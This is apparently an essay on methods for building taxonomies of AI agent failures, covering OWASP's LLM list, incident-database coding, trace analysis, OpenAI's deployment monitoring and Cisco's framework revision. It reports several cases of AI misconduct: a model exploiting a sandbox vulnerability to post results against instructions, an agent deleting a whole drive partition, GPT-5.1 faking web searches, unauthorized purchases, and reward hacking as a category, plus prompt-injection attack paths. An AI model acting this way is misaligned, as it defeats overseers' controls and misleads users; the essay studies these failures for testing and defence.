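Vulnerability databases list flaws found in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them. When companies work harder to secure a product, they often search it for flaws, which can add entries to these databases. This work could raise the count in a vulnerability database while lowering it in a database of harms. Counting the two separately would show whether this happened.

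Poor identification of causes is probably the most serious rival explanation. Prompt injection is a way into a system, while several other entries on the list describe what happens afterwards. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways in on the outside, conditions that make an attack worse in the middle, and final impacts at the center. A single attack can pass through all three rings. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025, for example, involved an injection by email that could cause a data leak. A classifier limited to one category might well label it sensitive information disclosure. If an incident report mentions only the leak, even a perfect classifier can't identify the injection.

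Sensitive information disclosure also complicates OWASP's argument. Companies have spent heavily on preventing data leaks for decades, yet this entry ranks high by both incidents and votes, so strong defensive effort doesn't always produce a low count. Leaks may be harder to prevent, or the law may more often require companies to disclose them, but in either case effort alone doesn't explain the difference in incident counts.

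Poor identification would be the easiest explanation to test, because OWASP already has the records. Reviewers could take a random sample of incidents filed under disclosure and excessive agency, read the original reports, and label the cause and the consequence separately. If injection caused many of them, its count is too low regardless of how good the defenses are.

Researchers could put decoy agents without special defenses online and record what happens to them to find out how often attackers try. Few attempts would suggest that attackers have better options, at least against targets of that kind. Companies' logs of blocked injections would also help, though they include false alarms and the companies' own tests.

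Testing the defense effect itself requires comparing similar companies with strong and weak defenses. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended companies should have many more harmful injections per agent. Those companies may also be worse at noticing injections, so investigators would have to examine both groups' logs instead of relying on reports. Existing databases are little help because the general ones don't consistently record how safeguards performed, as Kumar and colleagues found.

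Until someone does this work, OWASP has good reason to keep prompt injection on the list, because red-team evidence shows that the attack works. The incident count is weak evidence about whether it deserves first place. The defense effect also makes it hard to justify giving the count a fixed weight of 25%. If defenses keep most injections out of the count, it is weaker evidence about prompt injection than about misinformation, and OWASP should give it less weight when ranking prompt injection.

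### Reserved places in the web list

OWASP's older list for web applications handles the limits of data differently. OWASP (2017) announced that data would determine eight of the ten places in that year's edition and a survey of practitioners would determine the other two, because the list also needed to be forward-looking. Practitioners may notice a new weakness before it appears in the data, which describe weaknesses that people already know how to find and have had time to report.

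In *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science* (Miessler), an OWASP project leader objects that the security companies that submit data for the web list look for the flaws their business and training lead them to, and report them in different ways. Collecting more data doesn't remove a bias that the contributors share. Nor would it remove the biases in the 6,639 incidents behind the LLM list, which come from what people report to public databases.

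Reserving places lets readers tell which entries came from data and which from judgment, whereas a weighted average mixes the two in every position. The number of reserved places is as arbitrary as the 25% weight, and the method doesn't settle how to order the ten entries. But order matters less in a taxonomy that generates tests, because each entry needs scenarios whatever its rank. Under the web list's rule, prompt injection could have entered the LLM list through the survey and misinformation through the incident count, and OWASP would not have needed the defense effect to justify either.

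## Building and extending categories from incident databases

OWASP used incident records to reorder a list that experts had already written. Two academic studies from 2026 used such records to create categories. Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, read hundreds of incidents and built a list of failure modes from them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) extends another team's taxonomy with categories for workplace risks that did not fit it. Extending a taxonomy takes less reading than building a new one, but the result inherits the old structure. Wang and colleagues used only reported incidents, whereas 97% of the cases behind the workplace taxonomy were fictional cases generated by a language model.

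### Choosing the incidents

Wang and colleagues took their records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. On 17 June 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records and AIAAIC held 2,249. The AI Incident Database had 16 incidents with "agent" in the title and AIAAIC had 20, but only six appeared in both.

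The team collected product names from the AIAAIC records, checked more than 400 by hand, and retrieved every incident involving the 98 products that met their definition of an agent. They also retrieved incidents tagged "agentic" and incidents with "agent" or "bot" in the title. The three searches returned 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

They then checked each candidate against the news reports behind it and excluded 255:

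- 135 did not concern a real agent, for example because the system was speculative.
- 52 involved no actual failure or harm.
- 68 involved a failure outside the interaction between an agent and people, such as a dispute over training data.

These exclusions left 695 incidents and limited which categories the study could produce. The second probably removes many near misses. The third removes failures that occur entirely among agents, unless they affect people. The collusion between agents that worried the head of Microsoft Security would therefore produce no category here until it affected someone.

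### Open coding, splitting and merging

In open coding, researchers give each case a short descriptive label before they settle on any categories. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which sorted 385 software faults, describes two further stages. In axial coding, researchers group labels that share a cause, and in selective coding, they arrange those groups under a few large headings. The list of labels grows more slowly as the work proceeds, because coders reuse old labels where they can. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026), for instance, wrote a new definition only when no existing one fitted.

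Wang and colleagues took their top-level categories from the guidelines for human-AI interaction that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019, and derived only the failure modes beneath them bottom-up from the incidents. The guidelines cover four stages of use: initially, during interaction, when wrong, and over time. Wang and colleagues folded the first stage into the second, leaving three, because users of an agent keep having to ask what it is and what it can do while it works.

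Two authors drew 200 incidents at random. For each one, they described what had broken down between the agent and the people around it, assigned the description to a stage, and grouped similar descriptions into candidate modes. The whole team then discussed and revised the candidates. After each revision, the two authors recoded the 200 incidents to check that the new definitions still worked, and any problems were taken up in the next round. The process took more than sixteen rounds.

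Two incidents show why the team separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure". Apple's AI summary of news alerts named the winner of a darts championship before the final was played, and nobody had a chance to stop the notification. At an Australian telecommunications company, staff tried to stop a bot that kept sending out technicians by mistake, but it continued. A delay or an approval step might have prevented the first failure, while the second needed a working stop command.

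The team merged undisclosed access into "boundary violation" because they reasoned that an agent with access its users did not know about had also gone beyond what they understood they had delegated. For example, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 after it was asked to find cheap ones.

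This merge is harder to justify in a taxonomy used to generate tests, because the merged incidents can need different fixes. An accurate display of the chatbot's permissions would have addressed the Snapchat case, and a confirmation before payment would have addressed the egg purchase. Boundary violation became the largest mode, with 261 incidents, so a developer would probably want to divide it again before writing scenarios.

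The final list has 12 modes. In the table, low autonomy means a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. High autonomy means the agent led the work while the person delegated, approved or watched.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy incidents | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
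| | Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
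| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

An incident can have several modes, and the 695 incidents received 1,142 labels in all, or about 1.6 each.

### How well the coders agreed

To measure agreement, two of the authors independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the corpus. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of incidents on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters most for rare modes, because coders who rarely apply a mode will agree on most incidents anyway.

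An invented example shows what the lowest value in the table could mean. Suppose one coder applies "accumulated behavioral drift" to 11 of the 139 incidents and the other applies it to 10, with 8 incidents in common. They agree on 134 incidents, or 96.4%. They would agree on 86.0% by chance, so kappa is (0.964 − 0.860) / (1 − 0.860), or 0.74. Researchers usually consider that acceptable, but both coders applied the mode to only 8 of the 13 incidents where at least one did.

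Most of the values are higher, and they are good for work with news reports. They show that two people who had spent sixteen rounds on the definitions understood them the same way. A developer who has only the written codebook might agree with those two less often. High agreement also doesn't show that the modes are well chosen, since coders can apply a bad one consistently.

### What the saturation check can rule out

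A taxonomy is saturated when further cases from the same kind of source yield no new category. To test for saturation, Wang and colleagues drew 280 of the 2,775 records that their searches had not retrieved and screened them by the same criteria. They found 23 incidents (8.2%) that belonged in the corpus, all of which fitted existing modes. They concluded that the taxonomy was saturated even though the search had missed some incidents.

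If the sample is typical, the search missed about 228 relevant records and found roughly three-quarters of the total. Given sampling error alone, the number missed could be anywhere from about 150 to 330.

All 23 randomly sampled missed incidents fit the old modes, but at 95% confidence, up to about 12% of the missed incidents (about 28 of the 228) could still need a new one. If q is the share that would need a new mode, the chance that 23 random incidents all fit the old modes is (1 − q)^23. This chance falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/23), or about 0.12. The true number may well be zero, but the sample is too small to tell.

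To lower the limit to 5%, the team would need 59 relevant incidents with no new mode among them, which means screening about 720 records at the same hit rate. A limit of 1% would take about 300 relevant incidents, more than the estimated number missed, so the team might as well read all the remaining records.

The rest of the corpus is stronger evidence. The authors developed the modes on 200 incidents and then coded all 695, apparently without adding a mode for the other 495. For incidents of the kind their search retrieves, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the share that would need a new mode. The 23 are still useful because they test the modes on incidents that the search tends to miss.

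Both calculations assume that the coders would have recognized an incident that needed a new mode. Recognizing one takes judgment, and people who have just finished a taxonomy have some reason to make a case fit it. New coders could test this assumption by labeling the incidents without seeing the 12 modes.

The check also used the same two databases and exclusions as the main study, so it can't detect failures that companies handled internally or that nobody reported, as the authors acknowledge. Other sources give other categories. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) applied open coding to 150 production incidents with documented root causes, 97 from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of open-source projects and 53 from anonymized company reports. It identified 23 failure modes and arranged them by the boundary between components where each failure began. One of them, "agent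 starvation under load", doesn't resemble any of Wang and colleagues' modes.

Part of the difference comes from the research question, since Wang and colleagues were studying interaction with people and deliberately left out purely technical failures. But news reports would seldom contain enough detail to support a category for those failures anyway. Anyone claiming saturation should therefore state both the data source and the research question.

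### Why every mode appears at both levels of autonomy

All 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that people won't need to replace the taxonomy as agents become more autonomous, because greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its category. If that is right, maintainers can keep their leaf categories and spend their time on new scenarios.

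The examples under "no effective repair" take very different forms at low and high autonomy. In a low-autonomy case, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as having committed crimes he had reported on, and the false claims returned three days after they were removed. In a high-autonomy case, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

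Both cases fit the definition because the person affected could not fix the problem, but the first needs a correction that persists, and the second needs backups or a limit on what the agent can delete. A maintainer who adds leaf categories based on the control each case needs would separate them. "Unhealthy dependency" is broader still, and no single test could cover it. It includes both a teenager's attachment to a companion chatbot and a Tesla driver who, after months of using Autopilot, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute stretch.

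Breadth therefore explains much of the finding, as the authors partly concede. They call the presence of all the modes at both levels "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents". They also note that 453 of the 695 incidents (65%) were low-autonomy. A random sample of 200 would contain about 130 of these, so the team formed its categories largely from incidents involving chatbots and similar systems. A corpus with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories.

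The claim also rests on very few cases for two of the modes, with 6 low-autonomy incidents of "no timely intervention" and 5 high-autonomy incidents of dependency. Recoding a handful of incidents could leave a mode with no cases at one level. The imbalance between levels is more informative than the fact that both occur. "No timely intervention" applies to 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. The authors do not use such differences to draw conclusions about how common the failures are in deployment, but someone testing an autonomous agent would be wise to write several scenarios for "no timely intervention".

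The authors suggest that a product team go through all 12 modes and ask what users will be able to see, stop and undo at the intended level of autonomy. Broad modes suit this exercise because they keep the list short and stable. To generate tests, a developer could split each mode into a low-autonomy and a high-autonomy leaf, since they have already described how most modes differ between the two levels.

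Kumar and colleagues mapped records in the Agent Incident Registry to OWASP's separate list of ten risks for agents. All 451 records within the list's scope received at least one category, with an average of 2.14. Kumar and colleagues warn that "coverage is not independent validation". Rules alone assigned the categories for 175 of the records, and the categories overlap.

Another field in the same registry, however, sorts events by how they began into eight families of causes, one of which is "other", with 113 entries. Without an "other" option, coders may stretch the nearest category instead of showing where the taxonomy fails. Wang and colleagues' codebook has no such option among its 12 modes. Counting the incidents that fitted only loosely would have shown how difficult it was to place every incident.

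New coders could test the autonomy finding directly with existing data by deriving modes from only the 242 high-autonomy incidents, without seeing the published list. If they arrived at much the same 12 modes, the breadth of the modes and the chatbot-heavy corpus would be less likely explanations for the finding. If they instead divided the incidents into categories such as destructive commands, inherited permissions and unauthorized purchases, greater autonomy would require new leaves in the taxonomy.

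The paper notes that agents acting for people with conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller, could require a new mode. None of the 695 incidents involved such an agent.

### Making categories from what does not fit

La Malfa and colleagues wanted a taxonomy of risks from AI agents in the workplace. They worried that incident databases would miss slow harms, such as the loss of professional skills. So they took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to imagine up to five risks for each. This produced 8,356 scenarios.

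The study added 233 real cases to its invented scenarios and rewrote them in the same format. Of these, 222 were workplace incidents from three public databases, and 11 were failures from the "Agents of Chaos" red-team exercise.

They started with a 12-category taxonomy of harms from generative AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) had built it in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* by combining two earlier taxonomies and revising the result against 499 incidents from the same two databases that Wang and colleagues used.

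The extension had three steps. GPT-4o mini matched each invented scenario to the closest category or sub-category in the old taxonomy, while people matched the real cases by hand. Scenarios without a suitable match went into a remainder. The team then looked for recurring themes in the remainder and decided what to do with each one:

- If the theme fitted within an existing category, it became a new sub-category.
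- If it fitted no existing category, it became a new top-level category.

This rule is easy to follow, and it keeps old results comparable because most cases stay in the same category. But its outcome depends on how broadly people read the old categories. For example, the finished taxonomy has a top-level category called "operational failures". Another team might have filed disrupted work under the old "Financial & Business" category, although a financial analyst who tried both taxonomies said the old category captured lost productivity only indirectly.

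How many scenarios remain unmatched also depends on how strictly the model matches them to existing categories. A lenient model will match nearly all of them, while a strict one will leave many as candidates for new categories. Before accepting new categories, maintainers could have people match a random sample of the invented scenarios and check how many the model had forced into an existing category or wrongly left out.

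### How many additions rest on real events

The new taxonomy has 15 top-level categories, three more than the old one, and 44 sub-categories. The paper that introduces it counts 48 sub-categories in the old taxonomy, so the revision must have merged, removed or rearranged some categories as well as adding others. The number added therefore can't be found by subtraction. Li and colleagues themselves report 41 harms, perhaps because they leave out codebook entries that they never applied to an incident. A crosswalk, which is a table mapping old categories to new ones, would show how the categories changed.

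Only one of the 15 top-level categories, "Geopolitical and Security Risks", demonstrably depends on real events. La Malfa and colleagues state that this category and its sub-categories came from incidents and that none of the 8,356 invented scenarios fell under it. Each of the other 14 categories contains invented scenarios. Some may also draw on real cases, but the main text does not break the additions down by source.

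The 233 real cases made up only 2.7% of the material, but they yielded a category that did not appear in thousands of invented scenarios. This is probably because of how the authors generated the scenarios. A model given a nurse's or a manager's task will describe what could go wrong with that task, which seldom involves international security. The authors give a similar explanation for the small number of scenarios about effects on society.

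Invented scenarios can also supply categories for which databases have little evidence. The clearest example is "capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to check an agent's work, which accounts for 1,782 scenarios (21.3%). In 1,420 of these, workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Wang and colleagues' nearest mode, dependency, has 54 incidents, but only 5 are high-autonomy, and most of the others involve people who confided in a chatbot or asked one for advice.

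La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the number 1,782 is little evidence of how common the problem is. The prompt described their framework of risks, which mentions over-reliance on agents, so the model's output may partly repeat the prompt. A category supported only by such scenarios is in effect top-down, even though the team found it by sorting cases, because it comes from their framework and the model's training data.

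The category may still be right. The authors asked 45 workers in ten occupations to rate scenarios about their own jobs, and the average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5. The workers gave 450 sets of ratings, but these covered only 100 different scenarios, ten per occupation, or about 1% of the total. Workers are well placed to judge whether a risk sounds realistic, but they can't easily tell whether it will occur or whether the list omits something worse.

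How much real incidents add to a taxonomy also depends on how complete it was. Researchers had already studied harms thoroughly, and Li and colleagues found only one harm in their 499 incidents that earlier taxonomies had not named. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", after cases such as magazines that closed their submission pages because editors could not cope with the volume of AI-generated stories. The incidents changed their separate list of causes much more. That list started from a taxonomy of engineering failures, but many of the incidents came from the way people used a system, so the team added causes such as undisclosed use.

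La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether their additions helped. They gave 26 workers five risks each, drawn from invented scenarios and real incidents that the team had held back when building the taxonomy. The workers could categorize 97.7% of the 130 risks with the new taxonomy and 96.2% with the old one, a difference of two risks. They could categorize 96.9% with a third taxonomy, from the AI Risk Repository, but put 52% of the risks into a single category for AI system safety, failures and limitations.

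The three taxonomies differ little in coverage, because one very broad category in a taxonomy can include whatever its other categories miss. The new and old taxonomies differed slightly more in ease of use. Workers rated the new one 5.75 out of 7 and the old one 5.46, and in direct comparisons they preferred the new one 54 times and the old one 30 times, with 46 ties.

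## Categories from execution traces, deployment logs and user reports

Unlike an incident report, a trace exists even when nobody was harmed. Researchers can produce traces by running agents on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but the companies that run agents rarely share traces of real use.

### What a trace adds to a press report

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents divide up a task. In one trace, a phone agent did not tell its supervisor agent what format a username needed, and the supervisor did not ask. Repeated logins failed, and so did the task. The logins would have failed in the same way if the phone agent had explained the format but the supervisor had ignored the message or lost it from its context. Their taxonomy has a separate category for each of these causes, and an observer can tell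 them apart only by reading the messages between the agents.

The tool response just before an error can help explain it. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on medical records with a tool that returned only some of a patient's records by default. The agent often treated them as the complete history. The trace shows that the missing records never reached the agent, but someone who saw only the outcome would probably blame its reasoning. A suitable remedy was to have the tool report how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved.

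No patient was involved in these tests, so no incident database would list them. Failures in real use can also go unrecorded, because a faulty run may look normal. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any error signal. When three language models judged such runs from only the final response and the correct answer, they disagreed about the type of failure.

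### Coding the traces

Cemri and colleagues built their taxonomy, MAST, from 150 traces of five multi-agent systems working on programming and mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each of six experts spent over 20 hours on them. The experts used open coding and continued until they found no new failure modes in additional traces.

Three of the experts then independently labeled five traces in each of three rounds. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and added, removed, merged or redefined modes. Cohen's kappa reached 0.88, but the 0.79 on two systems not used to build the taxonomy is a better guide to how well the definitions apply to new systems.

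The latest version has 14 modes in three categories:

| Category | Share of labels | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Step repetition (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), loss of conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the agent's role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | Mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%), task derailment (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), conversation reset (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
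| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), premature termination (6.2%) |

The percentages come from a larger set of 1,642 traces. They add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all labeled failures, not of traces.

An earlier version of the taxonomy called the first category "specification issues", a name *LumiMAS* (2025) still used. The new name implies that more of the fault lies in how developers arrange the agents. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same underlying model. This supports the new name, since the improvement came from a change in workflow.

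OpenAI's o1 model, given the definitions and some examples, was the only source of failure labels for 1,432 of the 1,642 traces (87%). On traces that experts had also labeled, its accuracy was 94%, though that figure is inflated because most failure modes are rare. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had labeled, and about one in six of its own labels was wrong. The 0.85% figure for withheld information could easily be too high or too low by a large factor.

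A model that chooses among 14 definitions also can't propose a fifteenth. People have the same problem when they reuse a published list. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that anchored on a midpoint while trying to agree on a probability. The case fitted no MAST mode cleanly, so the paper assigned it to the closest one, mode 2.4. It described that mode as agents interpreting the same target differently, whereas Cemri and colleagues define it as withholding information.

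Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, chose six broad headings in advance but allowed new labels for failures that fitted none of them. They collected 3,211 failed runs in which several agents debated an answer, and used a language model to give each run short descriptive tags. They treated tags outside the six headings as gaps in the taxonomy, grouped similar ones, and had a second model decide whether each group needed a new label. They also split any leaf category with more than 600 distinct tags. This rule is easy to automate, but the split does not depend on whether the cases need different controls.

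Pitre and colleagues also ran a check that Wang and colleagues' study lacked. Annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 failed runs before they saw the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of its detailed labels and 98.1% fitted one of the broad headings. But the researchers had to match the descriptions to the labels, and they may have forced a few to fit.

### First errors and final harms

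Song and colleagues labeled each trace by the first subtask that the agent failed to complete. They ignored errors that the agent corrected without affecting the result. For example, the subtasks in a request to move a flight to the cheapest option include retrieving the customer's profile, finding the reservation, finding the cheapest alternative, judging whether the airline's rules allow the change, and making the change.

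They applied this method to 142 failed traces, with 3,656 turns in all, from three models and five benchmarks: airline bookings, retail orders, file management, medical records and customer relations. They identified six failure modes:

- The agent does not find all the information it needs.
- It loses track of where it is, such as which folder it is working in.
- It makes a mistake with information that a tool returned, such as a wrong average.
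- It breaks a rule of the business, or wrongly refuses something the rules allow.
- It does not follow the user's instructions.
- It runs out of turns or tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

Song and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators. Finding the first error takes judgment, because which error counts as first depends on how the annotator divides the task.

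Classifying by first error can give different categories from classifying by final harm. In these invented traces, an agent handles a hospital's records and orders:

| Trace | First error | Final harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only the first page of a record, misses an allergy and orders the drug | Incomplete retrieval | Injury to a patient |
| The agent reads about the allergy, overlooks it among other details and orders the drug | Misuse of retrieved information | Injury to a patient |
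| The agent reads only the first page of a record, misses a payment and bills the patient again | Incomplete retrieval | Financial loss |

Grouping incidents by first error puts the drug order based on one page with the double bill, and a tool that indicates when more pages remain might prevent both. Grouping them by final harm puts it with the other drug order, and a pharmacy system that checks allergies could stop both. A developer needs to test both controls. *AgentDoG* uses three dimensions, so its users don't have to choose between the two groupings.

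Labeling only the first error can also hide later ones. After Song and colleagues changed the tools, incomplete retrievals in 30 medical tasks fell from 10 to zero with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But the agents then gathered so much data that four tasks ran out of tokens, a failure that had not occurred in the medical tasks before. In the airline and retail tasks, agents that no longer made the earlier mistakes began to fail at following users' instructions. A category may therefore have no cases because no agent has got far enough to make that error, so maintainers should be slow to retire it.

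In debates between agents, the first error may not matter much. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful runs. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of successful runs and 35% of failed ones, but agents kept to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed runs and only 8% of successful ones. A taxonomy based on first errors would put many of these failures under reasoning, although the agents failed because they did not correct themselves.

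Step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, raises a similar doubt. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to another agent and found repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Some repetition is probably part of how an agent explores. Comparing failures with successes before adding a category would help keep such behavior out of the taxonomy, though a dangerous action should stay in it even if the agent completes the task.

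### From a deployment failure to a new test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures the company saw during limited internal use of a new model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which asked for submissions on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then published the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

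The agent's first error was to follow the contest's rules over the user's instruction. The final consequence was a public post that other contestants used in their own entries, which was not a severe harm. The most worrying step, the escape from the sandbox, came in between, and a maintainer who recorded only the first error and the final harm would leave it out. Labeling every step at which an agent crosses a limit would be safer.

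OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

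The post names no new categories and includes neither the tests nor the number of failures caught. Other developers can write scenarios from its examples, but they can't see how OpenAI grouped the failures or whether the new tests cover more than the original cases.

None of OpenAI's accounts discussed here follows a single user's report through to a named category and a new test. The closest is "calculator hacking", described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The answer could well be correct, so a user would have little reason to complain, but the tool calls show how the model used the browser.

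The paper describes a procedure for finding such behavior before a release:

1. Developers take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.
2. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet in the taxonomy.
3. The developers add any important ones and write a fixed set of grading instructions for each category.
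4. They use these to forecast how often each misbehavior will occur, then apply the same instructions to real conversations after the release.
5. A further audit looks for important misbehavior that the taxonomy still lacks.

Calculator hacking appeared in real use of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later established that the audit would have found it before release. By GPT-5.4, the company tracked it as one of 20 categories. The forecast for that model was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. The new category was right, but its first documented forecast would have badly misled anyone deciding whether the problem needed work.

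The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations. That is mildly reassuring about the taxonomy, but the only new misbehavior available to test the audit's sensitivity was calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because an unreleased model with live tools could do real damage during the test. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original trajectory, the code and past tool responses. A model used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance.

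### What users notice

Users can supply evidence that a trace lacks. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a person who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The damage appeared in the conversation only after the user ran the macro and came back to complain. Clarifying the request or making a backup would have helped, and a tester could write a scenario to check for either step.

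Sheahan used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. The models then grouped the problems they found into themes, which can uncover failures nobody thought to look for, such as ChatGPT repeatedly promising background work it could not do.

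However, the ratio is a poor guide to how many violations the method finds. If violations occurred in 2% of the conversations where mood worsened and 1% of the others, and mood worsened in a tenth of all conversations, about 82% of the violations would be in conversations that the search skipped. Sheahan reports that the models sometimes found problems that users had apparently missed, but only in conversations where something had upset the user. The method would therefore miss a conversation in which the user happily accepted a false answer.

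### Benchmarks and private logs

Benchmark traces are easier to obtain, but agents may behave differently in tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify trajectories, it labelled at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Test rules also cause failures. Song and colleagues allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, so their category for exhausted resources partly reflects those limits.

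Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure when the agents do not achieve the task's objectives, so a run in which an agent completes the task by breaking out of its sandbox could count as a success. MAST's failure mode for disobeying the task specification might cover some of these cases, but none of its 14 modes is specifically about exceeding permissions.

Categories also depend on how developers connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private, a situation missing from Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents. Its crosswalk to MAST marks failures as shared, more acute, changed in meaning or new, so developers can see which existing tests still apply. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, do not arise in that setting.

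Deployment logs solve some of these problems for the companies that own them. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, though they left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and, for the main study, coding agents. Outsiders have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. That is close enough to be useful for chatbots, but outsiders can learn little about agents with today's tools from conversations that old.

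Even a company with all its logs will miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing none. Developers still need red teams and categories written from theory to cover such failures.

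## Cisco's 2026 revision and how new categories are named

When maintainers add a category for a failure, they have to name it, number it and distinguish it from neighboring categories. Cisco did all three in September 2026, when it added a category in version 2 of its AI taxonomy. Its boundary rules are unusually explicit, but it gave the new category a code that had meant something else in version 1.

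### Merging prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1 of the framework, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. An objective is what an attacker wants, such as a stolen model, and a technique is a way to get it. Each entry's code shows where it belongs, so AISubtech-3.1.2 is the second variant of the first technique under objective 3.

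Version 1 of Cisco's taxonomy put prompt injection under "goal hijacking" (OB-001) and gave jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, their own objective (OB-002). Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) listed the two as separate threats when the taxonomy launched. But Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which announced version 2, says that five researchers asked to classify the hardest attacks would probably disagree. The overlap between the two categories makes automatic detectors less reliable, because they have to learn a distinction that human labelers can't apply consistently.

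Cisco gives no figures for this disagreement, but the old list supports its argument. Version 1 listed both obfuscation (disguising an instruction) and attacks that work through several agents three times, under direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks.

Version 2 puts injection and jailbreaks together under goal hijacking. The lower levels still separate attacks by features that affect the defense, such as where the input came from. This suits developers who write tests from the lowest level, since an instruction hidden in a web page needs a different control from one that a user types. But people who count only objectives can't separate jailbreaks, where the user is usually misusing the model, from indirect injections, where the user is usually a victim.

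### Failures without an outside instruction

The larger change is a new objective, "agentic autonomy failures", with three techniques and eight subtechniques. The techniques are:

- **Excessive agency:** the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval it was supposed to wait for.
- **Goal drift:** it substitutes another goal, adds unauthorized work, or gradually abandons its constraints over a long session.
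- **Reward hacking:** it pursues the appearance of success, for example by getting around a check on its work.

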